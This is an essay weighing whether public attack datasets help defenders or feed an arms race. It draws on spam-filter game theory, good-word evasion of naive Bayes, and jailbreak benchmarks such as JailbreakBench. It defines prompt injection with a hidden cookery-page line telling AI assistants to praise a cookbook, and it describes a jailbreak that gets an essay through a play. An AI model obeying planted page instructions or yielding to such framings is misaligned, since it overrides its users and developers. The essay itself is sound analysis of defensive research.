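# Public attack datasets: do they produce lasting defenses or feed an arms race?

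## Attack datasets, the two claims about them, and how to test durability

An attack dataset, also called an attack corpus, is a collection of inputs that people made to defeat a filter or a model. It may hold junk emails, web pages built to fool a search engine, or prompts that got a chatbot to break its rules. Most collections also label each input as an attack or harmless. Researchers were sharing spam this way by the early 2000s, and the collections have since grown very large. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies on attacks and defenses for language models, released JailbreakDB, a corpus of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and more than a million harmless prompts for comparison.

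Attack datasets are published to help defenders. Developers who want to block attacks need examples to learn from and test on, and few can collect enough alone. But attackers can download the same files. Some researchers hold that publication gives defenders lasting protection. Others hold that it feeds an arms race, in which each side keeps adapting to the other and neither gains a lasting advantage. Email and web spam provide about two decades of evidence on the question, and attacks on language models have begun to provide more.

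### Four kinds of attack

Email spam is unsolicited commercial email from someone the recipient does not know. Fawcett adopts this strict definition in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. A typical example is a mortgage refinancing offer sent to a student who doesn't own a house. Web spam targets search engines rather than readers. Spammers create pages or links to rank a site higher in search results than its content deserves. For example, a shop might repeat "garden hose" four hundred times in white text on a white background.

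Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in data the model will read. For example, a cookery site could hide a line asking any AI assistant that summarizes the page to praise the author's cookbook. A jailbreak is a prompt from the user that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil whose AI tutor won't write essays might ask it for a play in which a character reads one aloud.

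### What a publisher can release

"Publishing attack data" can mean releasing any of four things, and they are worth different amounts to an attacker.

Some publishers hold back even the attack texts, which are the raw inputs. Fawcett describes an early public dataset, "spambase", whose contributors reduced their mail to word frequencies to protect their privacy. This made it hard for other researchers to try new ways of processing the text.

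Some datasets only label each message as spam or legitimate, but others record much more. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, stores with each prompt the harmful goal, the model's response, the number of queries the attack needed and a verdict on whether it worked. The verdict is probably more useful to an attacker than the prompt, because it shows which attempts are worth copying.

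Anyone who has the defense's rules or weights has the filter itself and can compute any message's score on their own computer. Access to verdicts is weaker, because an attacker can submit an input and see whether it passes, but not why. A spammer can get a little of this access by opening any free mail account, sending it a draft and checking the spam folder.

A publisher can release some materials and withhold others. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that the disclosure debate wrongly assumed all or nothing. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) publish the attack classification, scoring rubric and automated judge's measured error rates for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They withhold the attack prompts, the code and the judge's decision thresholds, which authorized auditors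 can inspect under controlled conditions. They treat every release as irreversible.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The four items are less separate than they look, and the simplest spam filter shows why. A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail. For each word it compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail, and the logarithm of that ratio becomes the word's weight. The score of a new message is the sum of the weights of its words:

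$$\text{score} = \sum_i \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The filter flags a message if its score passes a threshold. The formula follows from Bayes' rule on the assumption that words occur independently within each class. The method is called "naive" because that assumption is false, since words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together. Strictly, the sum also needs a starting term, the logarithm of the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail. This term is zero when half of all mail is spam.

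In an invented example, "refinance" is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "mortgage" 20 times and "free" 5 times. Their weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 3.9, 3.0 and 1.6, so a message containing all three words scores 8.5.

The threshold depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. If losing a legitimate message is *c* times as bad as letting a spam through, the filter should flag a message only when the odds of spam exceed *c* to 1, so the threshold is log *c*. Fawcett reports that one early filter, by Sahami and colleagues, required a probability of 0.999. That means odds of 999 to 1 and a threshold of 6.9, which the mortgage message exceeds. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", which is 20 times as common in legitimate mail and so weighs −3.0, the score drops to 5.5 and the message passes. Spammers were already doing this when Fawcett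 wrote, adding ordinary English words that the recipient's mail program would hide or show unobtrusively.

The weights come from counting words in the labeled training messages, so anyone with those messages and labels can compute the same weights. For this kind of filter, publishing the whole training set therefore amounts to publishing the filter. A defender who also trains on private mail is better protected, because the attacker can then build only an approximate copy, though possibly a good one.

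### Measuring a defense

A filter's detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both, so a detection rate is informative only at a stated false-positive rate. The organizers of a 2003 data-mining contest on spam, for example, capped false positives at 1%.

Language models need the same discipline. JailbreakBench pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, gave nothing away to the most popular hand-written jailbreak on the site Jailbreak Chat, which looks like excellent security until one learns that it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. (Some of those are borderline by design, but another open model, Vicuna, refused only 9%.)

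An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to defense. Hong and colleagues compared models' responses to harmful requests before and after an attack rewrote them. On 20.3% of prompts, the five models they ran locally answered the original request but gave no harmful answer to the rewritten one. The rate was 4.2% for the six models they reached through a public interface. Sometimes the rewritten request was too hard for the model to understand, and that kind of protection would disappear once someone installed a more capable model.

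Durability tests can use static or adaptive attacks. A static attack was fixed before the defense existed, so every entry in a published test set is static with respect to later defenses. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defense under test. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in the worst case. A filter that stops every message in an old archive may still fail against someone who experiments on it.

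Finally, filters can become less accurate even when no opponent is trying to evade them. One cause is distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a defense learned from and the data it later receives. Fawcett tracked words in one man's spam from 2002 and found that "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in the same week, as a bank-transfer fraud became popular. In April 2003 a wave of spam advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, and within months the words specific to it had lost most of their value for identifying spam. Sellers had changed products, and there is no sign that they did so to evade filters. The proportion of spam also changes. In one mailbox, its daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month, which shifts the starting term of the naive Bayes score by almost 3, as much as the word "mortgage" does in the example above.

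By contrast, the dots in spellings like "v.ia.g.ra" serve only to evade the filter. Both kinds of change lower the detection rate, so you can't tell from a graph of that rate over time which kind caused a drop.

### The two claims

The argument for publication rests on three premises: attackers already have the attacks, defenders learn from them, and what defenders learn carries over to attacks not yet published. Chao and colleagues defend the release of their jailbreak prompts in roughly this way. They write that the code for most jailbreak methods is already public and that search engines already supply most of the information the prompts extract. They also expect the collection to help, because training a model on jailbreak prompts is a promising way to harden it. The first two points are about harm. The third is a forecast of the benefit, which will be small unless the training also protects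 against unpublished attacks.

The argument against also has three premises: defenders learn only the published examples, attackers gain ideas and a way to test variants offline without the defender noticing, and attackers adapt with less effort than defenders do. Maple and colleagues make the first point when they warn that developers can train against public prompts, which raises test scores without making the model more robust. They add that releasing exact prompts and templates may make misuse easier.

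JailbreakBench's own results give the critics some support. The Jailbreak Chat prompt worked on 90% of harmful requests with Vicuna and on none with OpenAI's GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4 against the prompt because it was so popular. An attack that combined a hand-tuned template with random search still succeeded on 78% of requests with the same GPT-4. If they are right about the patch, publicity led OpenAI to block one attack, but the fix did little to stop another. This evidence covers only one prompt and one company, though, and nobody outside OpenAI could see what the patch consisted of.

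The history of spam suggests that attackers have the easier task, but that defenders can sometimes adapt with little effort. A spammer needs one variant that gets through, while the defender must catch it without flagging more legitimate mail. Fawcett thought it "just a matter of time" before spammers got round any new filter. But he also describes a simple and effective response to spammers who broke up words with stray punctuation and fake formatting codes. Some filters stripped out these additions and counted their presence as further evidence of spam. A 2004 analysis set out to model which side uses more resources per round, treating the filter and the spammer as players in a game.

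The most important premise is that lessons from old attacks carry over to new ones. If they do, a defender can tolerate attackers reading the data. If they don't, the dataset still protects against the many people who reuse old attacks, but it cannot produce a durable defense. A defense is durable if it still works, at an acceptable false-positive rate, against attacks that people create after its deployment to defeat it.

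### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security had this quarrel long before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity; soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each is right. His 2004 article, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and crosses the two answers:

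| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Advocates of publishing attack data place it in the open-source cell. Critics who think defenders learn only the published examples place it in the military cell. It arguably fits best under information sharing, because the data helps both attackers and defenders. The obvious policy in that cell is to share the data with defenders and keep it from attackers, which is close to what MLCommons does. Swire cautions that disclosure helps defense more when there are many outside users and no way to reach only the friendly ones, conditions that fairly describe spam filtering in 2004.

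Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), explains when secrecy works. His example is a pit covered with leaves, which catches the first trespasser but not the second if trespassers can attack repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another. Firewalls and mass-market software face these conditions, so hiding how they work adds little security. Spam filters face them in an extreme form because sending another message costs so little.

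Swire allows two exceptions, and both apply to filters. The first is for defenses that, like a hidden camera and unlike a pit, don't reveal themselves when they work. A filter that silently drops a message is more like the camera than one that returns the message with an error notice. The second is for defenders who keep filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that every attack is in effect a first attack. Frequent retraining on fresh private data might do the same for a filter.

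The replies to Swire raised the test-bench problem. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a post on a security mailing list, objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as he likes and needs only one copy. Swire answered that this fails when the program runs on somebody else's machine and the attacker lacks continuous access. The same distinction applies to publishing a filter's weights versus exposing only its verdicts. The operator of a hosted filter can limit the number of tries and monitor who makes them, which isn't possible once an attacker has downloaded the filter.

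A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), challenged the assumption that attackers already know everything. The post argued that information about weaknesses moves through public, restricted and underground channels, that outsiders can hardly tell how good the underground channel is, and that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in the comments that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate. He took the post to imply that an attacker needs only enough information to get started, and replied that, to the extent this is right, there is less reason to withhold information. Neither had measurements. People usually just assert that attackers already have the information, which could easily be true of professional spammers but not of amateurs.

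### Shevlane and Dafoe on publishing AI research

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, and critics objected with arguments borrowed from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that those arguments apply to AI. They argue that publishing a software flaw usually helps defense because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Other fields lack one or more of these advantages. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the main remedy was to replace the locks.

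Their framework covers whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also covers how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can be spread. The attackers who gain most are in the framework's "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

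Ready-made attack texts extend that zone to less skilled attackers, since copying takes no skill. But a filter trained on the same texts should catch copied attacks most easily. Releasing code, weights or verdicts does more for capable attackers, who will use them to make new attacks.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a popular defense of publication, that the literature already contains most of a result or that a rival will publish it soon. They say a researcher should instead ask which decision the whole field ought to take. Under that rule, the point that most jailbreak code is already public does not count in JailbreakBench's favor. The rule makes sense as a norm for a field, but it seems too strict for one team deciding about one dataset, because files already on the internet will stay there whatever the team does.

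Their best experimental evidence comes from Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news. When its makers kept only the Grover articles that passed the detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. An attacker can therefore use the detector to filter articles, and the defender can train on the filtered articles. Which side gains the advantage then depends on how fast each can repeat its step.

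Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. That reason applies only partly to attack datasets. A mail provider can update its filter overnight for every customer, though Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It is less clear that a full solution exists, because retraining a filter on last year's attacks does not remove the vulnerability the way a software patch can.

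Later papers disagree. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agrees that openness favors offense when AI models are released, though these are much more powerful than a list of prompts. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from computer security. It argues that giving researchers access tends to produce more robust systems, and that shutting them out does not make them go away. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field rewards new attacks more than new defenses. If so, a published attack may attract many readers but few people working on a fix. The paper concedes that attack-heavy research can still be reasonable where the threats are poorly understood.

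### Four questions for each case

To settle whether lessons carry over, we need evidence from particular datasets and the defenses people built on them, because general arguments will not be enough. The same questions apply to each of the nine cases examined here, five from spam and four from language models.

An account of each case should specify whether texts, labels, the filter's rules or weights, or access to its verdicts were made public, because a case in which only old messages were public provides little evidence about the danger of releasing a filter.

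Defenders who use an attack dataset usually leave evidence in papers and products. Attackers rarely do, so researchers often have to infer their use from attacks that resemble the dataset's contents. A lack of evidence is therefore weak grounds for concluding that attackers ignored the dataset.

The useful measure of how long a defense lasts is its detection rate, at a fixed false-positive rate, on attacks that appeared after it went into service. A high score on a held-out part of the same dataset does not show durability, because those attacks are as old as the ones the defense was trained on.

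Two kinds of evidence help show whether a defense got worse because attackers adapted to it or because its inputs changed for ordinary reasons. If harmless inputs also drifted, and the false-positive rate rose with them, ordinary change explains at least part of the decline. If the new attacks contain features whose only use is to change the filter's score, like the dots in "v.ia.g.ra", attackers were targeting the filter.

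## The 2004 game model of spam filtering

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between two players, one who picks a filter and one who picks changes to the spam. The spammer tries to get a message under the filter's threshold while changing it as little as possible, for example by adding the word "meeting" to a mortgage offer. The paper solves this optimization problem and then works out how a filter should respond to a spammer who uses the solution.

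The model is relevant to publishing attack datasets because its spammer knows everything about the filter, including the weight of every word. A real spammer would know roughly as much if a defender released the training messages and labels. But the spammer in the experiments was a program, so the results show what a fully informed attacker could do, and real spammers may have done much less.

### The players' payoffs

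In the experiments the filter's owner gains 1 for each message classified correctly and loses 1 for each spam message delivered. Blocking a legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered, gets nothing for a blocked one, and pays for every change. The spammer's expected payoff is

$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\Big[\,U_A\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big]$$

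where *x* is the message as first written, *y* is its true class, *A(x)* is the version the spammer sends and *C* is the filter's verdict on that version. *W* is the total cost of the changes, added up feature by feature. In the simplest version a feature is the presence or absence of one word, and adding a word costs 1. Legitimate senders change nothing.

The cost of a change mostly represents lost sales, since a delivered advertisement that no longer sells the product is useless to a spammer. The filter owner's payoff has the same form, with the cost of measuring features replacing the cost of changing them. For email, the measurement cost is close to zero.

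### The cheapest disguise

If the filter already passes a spam message, the spammer leaves it alone. Otherwise the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold:

$$\min \sum_i W_i\,\delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \ge \text{gap}, \qquad \delta_i \in \{0,1\}$$

The gap is how far the message's score is above the threshold, *g* is how much a change lowers the score, and δ is 1 for the changes the spammer makes. If the cheapest disguise costs more than the 20 units that delivery is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

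Suppose a spam message scores 2.4 above the threshold, and the best three "good" words available have weights of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.8. Adding two of them lowers the score by at most 1.7, which is not enough. Adding all three lowers it by 2.5, so the message passes by 0.1. The spammer gains 20 in utility from getting the message through and loses 3 by adding the words.

When every word has the same cost, the spammer can add words in order of strength. When costs differ, choosing the words becomes the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues approximated the solution closely by rounding the weights and using dynamic programming. Their program took under 5 milliseconds per message when words had equal costs and about half a second when longer words cost more.

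### The filter's reply

The filter now has to allow for the possibility that a harmless-looking message is disguised spam. Legitimate mail hasn't changed, and neither has the overall share of spam. Only one quantity in the naive Bayes calculation needs correcting, the probability that a spammer sends this exact message:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum runs over every original message that the spammer would have turned into *x′*. To find them, the filter removes words from *x′* and rechecks the score. A word can belong to a cheapest disguise only if the filter would catch the message without it, because otherwise the spammer would have left it out.

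In the example, the disguised message scores 0.1 below the threshold. Removing the strongest good word puts it 0.8 above, and removing either of the others puts it 0.7 above, so all three words are suspect. Suppose each occurs in one spam message in a hundred. Then the version without the three words was originally 99³, or about 970,000, times as common in spam as the disguised version. The spammer now sends the disguised version instead, so it takes on the other version's probability. This adds 13.8, the natural logarithm of 970,000, to the message's score, which ends up 13.7 above the threshold.

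Dalvi and colleagues found that a shortcut worked well in practice. It counts only the originals that differ from the message by a single feature. In the example it adds 5.7 instead of 13.8, which is still more than enough. Most legitimate messages should be safe from either version, because they score so far below the threshold that removing one word makes no difference.

### Results on Ling-Spam

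Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on Ling-Spam, a public corpus of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. These are the numbers of spam messages missed, out of 481, when blocking a legitimate message cost 10:

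| Spammer's method | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got all the spam past the plain filter. The aware filter missed only 93 messages, one fewer than the plain filter had missed before the attack, so it cancelled the attack but barely improved on the original filter. The spammer presumably left those 93 unchanged because they had already passed without disguise. The aware filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms.

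The plain filter wrongly flagged only two legitimate messages, and the aware filter flagged none, except in the synonym test, where it flagged one. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was set at 1,000, the plain filter missed 165 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it, and the aware filter missed 164.

Linguists' discussions are unusually easy to tell from advertisements, so these figures probably overstate both filters' performance. A second corpus held 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones, all about conferences or jobs. The attack did more damage on this corpus, pushing the plain filter's average payoff below zero, but the aware filter again caught a large share of the spam. Aside from the effect of the different proportions of spam, filters trained on Ling-Spam did only slightly worse on the second corpus than filters trained on that corpus. Ordinary distribution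 shift between the two corpora therefore did much less harm than a deliberate attack.

### Why the word weights oscillate

The filter's owner can also respond by retraining it. Suppose the three good words in the example each occur in 1% of spam, and in 2.5%, 2.2% and 2.2% of legitimate mail, which gives the weights above. If spammers start using the words and each then occurs in 2% of spam, retraining moves the weights to about −0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The disguised message now scores 2.0 above the threshold, so the filter catches it. If most spam contained the words, their weights would become positive and the filter would treat them as evidence of spam.

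Dalvi and colleagues ran this process for many rounds on Ling-Spam. In each round, the spammer disguised the original spam against the latest naive Bayes model, the aware filter classified the result, and a new naive Bayes model learned from those labels. The aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff oscillated between two values.

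The cause is the mail each new model was trained on. In one round the spammer adds the best good words, so they become common in spam and lose their value as a disguise. In the next round the spammer drops them and uses others. In that round's mail, the first set of words appears only where it normally occurs, mostly in legitimate messages, so the model trained on that mail gives those words strongly negative weights again and the spammer can go back to using them.

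In this arms race, the filter kept relearning what it had learned two rounds earlier rather than getting steadily worse. This happened because each round's training data replaced the previous round's.

### Where the assumptions give way

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer also knows the filter's model. They concede that this is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess. (Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to discover the filter by probing it.)

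The spammer's costs are difficult to estimate. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, tried to tune a cost parameter on the most recent mail available before the test period. The parameter had almost no effect on accuracy for that mail, so they could not use it to choose a value, although the parameter mattered more for mail that arrived later. But a wrong estimate may be tolerable. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, trained filters against one cost formula and attacked them with another, and the filters still performed well.

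The assumption that the spammer keeps treating the filter as naive Bayes is more damaging. Dalvi and colleagues defend it by noting that a naive Bayes model trained on the aware filter's verdicts performed about as well as the aware filter. That result shows that the spammer faced a competent filter, but not that the spammer's strategy against it was good.

In the worked example, a spammer who understood the reply could beat it by adding two more words, each with a weight of −0.7. The message would then score 1.5 below the threshold, and would still be 0.6 below if its strongest word were removed. No word would look like part of a minimum-cost disguise, so the correction would add nothing and the message would pass. The total cost would be 5 out of a possible 20. The reply works only against a spammer who makes no more changes than the original filter requires, and Dalvi and colleagues left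 the best attack on an aware filter as an open problem.

The 2004 paper also left open the case of several attackers, which is the normal one for email. A second spammer who has never heard of good words might send ordinary, undisguised spam. Plain naive Bayes flags it, but the aware filter's formula assumes that any spammer who could profitably disguise a message would have done so. The aware filter therefore gives the message a probability of zero under spam and delivers it. It also has fewer false positives for the same reason, since borderline legitimate messages look like undisguised spam. An operator could fix the problem by running both filters and blocking whatever either one flags, though this would bring back the plain filter's few false positives.

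### When an equilibrium exists

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A filter at equilibrium would stop getting worse as spammers adapt, though its detection rate might be poor. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They did not try to find one in the general case, because the number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

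Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, proposed conditions under which a broader class of games, where both players move at once, has exactly one equilibrium. Kanzow then found a flaw in the proof, and the three published a corrected version in 2012. In that version, at least one equilibrium exists if both players' cost functions are smooth and convex and each player chooses from a bounded, continuous range of options. The equilibrium is unique if the two players' loss functions also have matching curvature and the penalties on large filter weights and on large changes to the mail are strong enough together. Roughly, the more freely spammers can change their mail, the less the filter can safely rely on any single feature.

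A unique equilibrium matters because players who aim for different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. In Brückner and colleagues' experiments, repeated runs reached the same solution even when the penalties were only a quarter of the required strength. When the penalties were an eighth of that strength or less, some runs did not converge or converged to different solutions.

They also tested the equilibrium filters on real mail that arrived after the training data, which is much closer to a durability test than anything in the 2004 paper. One collection held about 170,000 messages gathered by an email provider between 2007 and 2010. Across four collections, an equilibrium version of the support vector machine, a standard classifier, was significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 comparisons and worse in 2. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and it nearly vanished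 on a collection that covered only a few months. The scores combined precision and recall, so they don't give a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They also don't separate evasion from ordinary change in the mail.

Preparing a filter for an attack lowers its score if no attack comes. On the provider's mail, the equilibrium version of logistic regression scored 0.924 when senders changed nothing, while the ordinary version scored 0.957. When a simulated sender played the equilibrium strategy, the equilibrium version scored 0.925 and the ordinary version fell to 0.912.

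These results don't carry over neatly to a spammer who either adds a word or doesn't, because those choices aren't continuous. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) allowed any filter over a finite set of messages and found that the defender has to randomize. An attacker can evade any fixed filter, and the defender can learn to catch any fixed evasion, so only randomized strategies are stable, as in rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates normal behavior, but only the kinds that benefit the attacker most.

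Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extended this to a defender who faces several types of attacker and doesn't know which one is present. This extension drops two of the 2004 assumptions, known attacker payoffs and a single attacker. Equilibria again exist only in random strategies. In the basic model the defender knows how common each type is, but they also show that a defender can learn a good filter without knowing this in advance.

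Randomizing may not help much against bulk spam. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who switches between two filters. The best policy was to use each filter half the time against targeted attacks, but usually to use only the more accurate one against indiscriminate attacks. Their attacker could manipulate only one filter at a time, which may explain much of why their results differ from those of Dritsoula and colleagues.

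### When retraining is enough

Even if an equilibrium exists, taking turns may never reach it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker can shift its average value in each class to or past the midpoint between the two classes. Whenever training puts a positive weight on such a feature, the attacker pushes the feature past the midpoint, and the next round of training can't give it a positive weight. The same happens in reverse with a negative weight. If there are enough of these features, the weights never converge.

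Yet the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. Good words are a nearly perfect example of such features, since anyone can type them. The proof covers a different learning method and continuous features, so it explains the Ling-Spam cycle only by analogy.

Research on models that change their own future data supports the same conclusion. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) showed that repeated retraining converges when the data respond only mildly to the deployed model. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that this guarantee fails without the theorem's conditions. Spam is unlikely to meet them, because a small change in a filter's weights for two words can make every spammer switch from one word to the other.

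Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows what can tame a stronger response. In the simplest case, each retrained predictor depends on the previous one as follows:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^{*} + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here *f\** is a signal that the model cannot influence, α is its strength, β is the model's influence on its own future data, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. The theory is general, not specific to spam. If β is −1, the data exactly reverse the last model's effect, and without a penalty the predictor alternates between two values forever, much as the Ling-Spam filter did. With δ set to 1, its distance from the resting point halves each round. For spam, the stable signal would be whatever the seller can't disguise, such as a way for the customer to buy.

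Li and colleagues found a more direct cure in keeping the old attacks. Their procedure trains a filter, computes the best disguise for each spam message against it, adds these disguises to the training data, and repeats until no new ones appear. At that point the training data contain the attacker's best reply to the final filter. The training error is therefore an upper bound on the lowest error that any filter of that kind could achieve against the attacker, and the procedure lowers this bound by minimizing the training error.

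In practice, the retraining stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On the Enron email corpus, with 2,000 word features, retrained filters stayed accurate under simulated attack. Retraining also did not significantly reduce accuracy on unattacked test data, though that test used images of handwritten digits rather than email. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes old attacks or gives them less weight, and the 2004 game removed them every round.

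The guarantee also depends on how well the defender imitates the attacker, and it no longer applies if real spammers find better disguises than the simulated ones. Li and colleagues partly tested this with data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing messages past a filter. They trained a new filter against a model of those people's behavior, and it handled the recorded attempts much better than an ordinary filter did. But the participants had been attacking an earlier filter, so this was a static test of the new one.

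### What the model implies about publishing attack data

The 2004 model can't measure the harm from releasing a dataset, because it assumes the spammer already knows everything. It does show which parts of a dataset would help a spammer who knows less. The most effective disguises use words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Someone with only a spam archive can tell which words are rare in spam, but not which are common in legitimate mail. The legitimate mail in a labelled corpus may therefore help a spammer more than the spam does.

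The oscillation gives defenders a reason to keep and share old attacks. A trick may have disappeared from current mail only because filters learned to detect it, and it can return once they no longer do. An archive keeps filters from losing that ability. It can't replace the simulated attacks in Li and colleagues' procedure, because those target the defender's current filter, while a published message targeted someone else's old one. A program that generates disguises would be more useful than a fixed list of them to both defenders and spammers.

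Publishing a filter's verdicts can reveal almost as much as publishing the filter itself. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a filter efficiently from labelled examples, an attacker can learn it just as efficiently from enough of its verdicts. Their experiments on Enron email supported this, more strongly for the better learning algorithm. Switching randomly between two filters made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the benefit shrank as both filters trained on more data and became more similar.

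If the defender releases the filter itself, the defender moves first and the attacker can study the filter before responding. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) trained filters for this situation, assuming that an attacker with several equally good replies picks the one that hurts the defender most. These filters predicted later spam and fake reviews more accurately than an earlier model of the same kind. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best worst-case result, so the defender could publish the probability of using each filter without loss, provided nobody could see which filter was in use for a given message.

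The 2004 filter has no such protection. It recovered almost completely from an attacker who knew every word weight, but it would fail against one who knew how the filter's reply worked and could use two extra words. A defender using it could publish the training mail but would need to keep the reply secret.

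## Good word attacks built from public text collections

In a good word attack, a spammer pads spam with good words. The spammer in the 2004 game knew the weight of every word in the filter, but real spammers have to find good words for themselves. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how effective these attacks could be when spammers used text that anyone could download.

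Lowd and Meek trained the filters under attack on 500,000 private messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's free mail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate before May 2004. The simulated attacker never saw these messages, but had one month of spam from SpamArchive, a public collection, and four public sources of ordinary English: Reuters news articles from 1987, word counts for written and for spoken British English, and a list of the most common words in 1992 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

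Lowd and Meek tested two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both add up one weight per word, but the maximum entropy filter learns all its weights together to fit the labels as well as possible. It missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that 10% of legitimate mail was flagged. That rate is high, though some of it reflects users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were easier to beat.

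### What public text reveals about a private filter

Lowd and Meek scaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Words whose weights sum to −1 will then get half of all blocked spam through. From the typical weight of the words on a list, they estimated how many a spammer would have to add:

| What the attacker has | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
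|---|---|---|
| A dictionary | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| Public English text | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Public English text and public spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| A dictionary and 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| A dictionary and 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because spammers had been doing it for some time, so on average a random word made a message look more like spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports a similar failure in his own 2004 test, where only 0.04% of small spam messages padded with random words got through.

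Adding common English words helped, but a short advertisement would need a thousand or more of them, which is impractical. Ranking words by how much more often they occurred in the English text than in SpamArchive's spam worked much better. With the Reuters articles, this cut the number of words needed against naive Bayes from 1,350 to 112.

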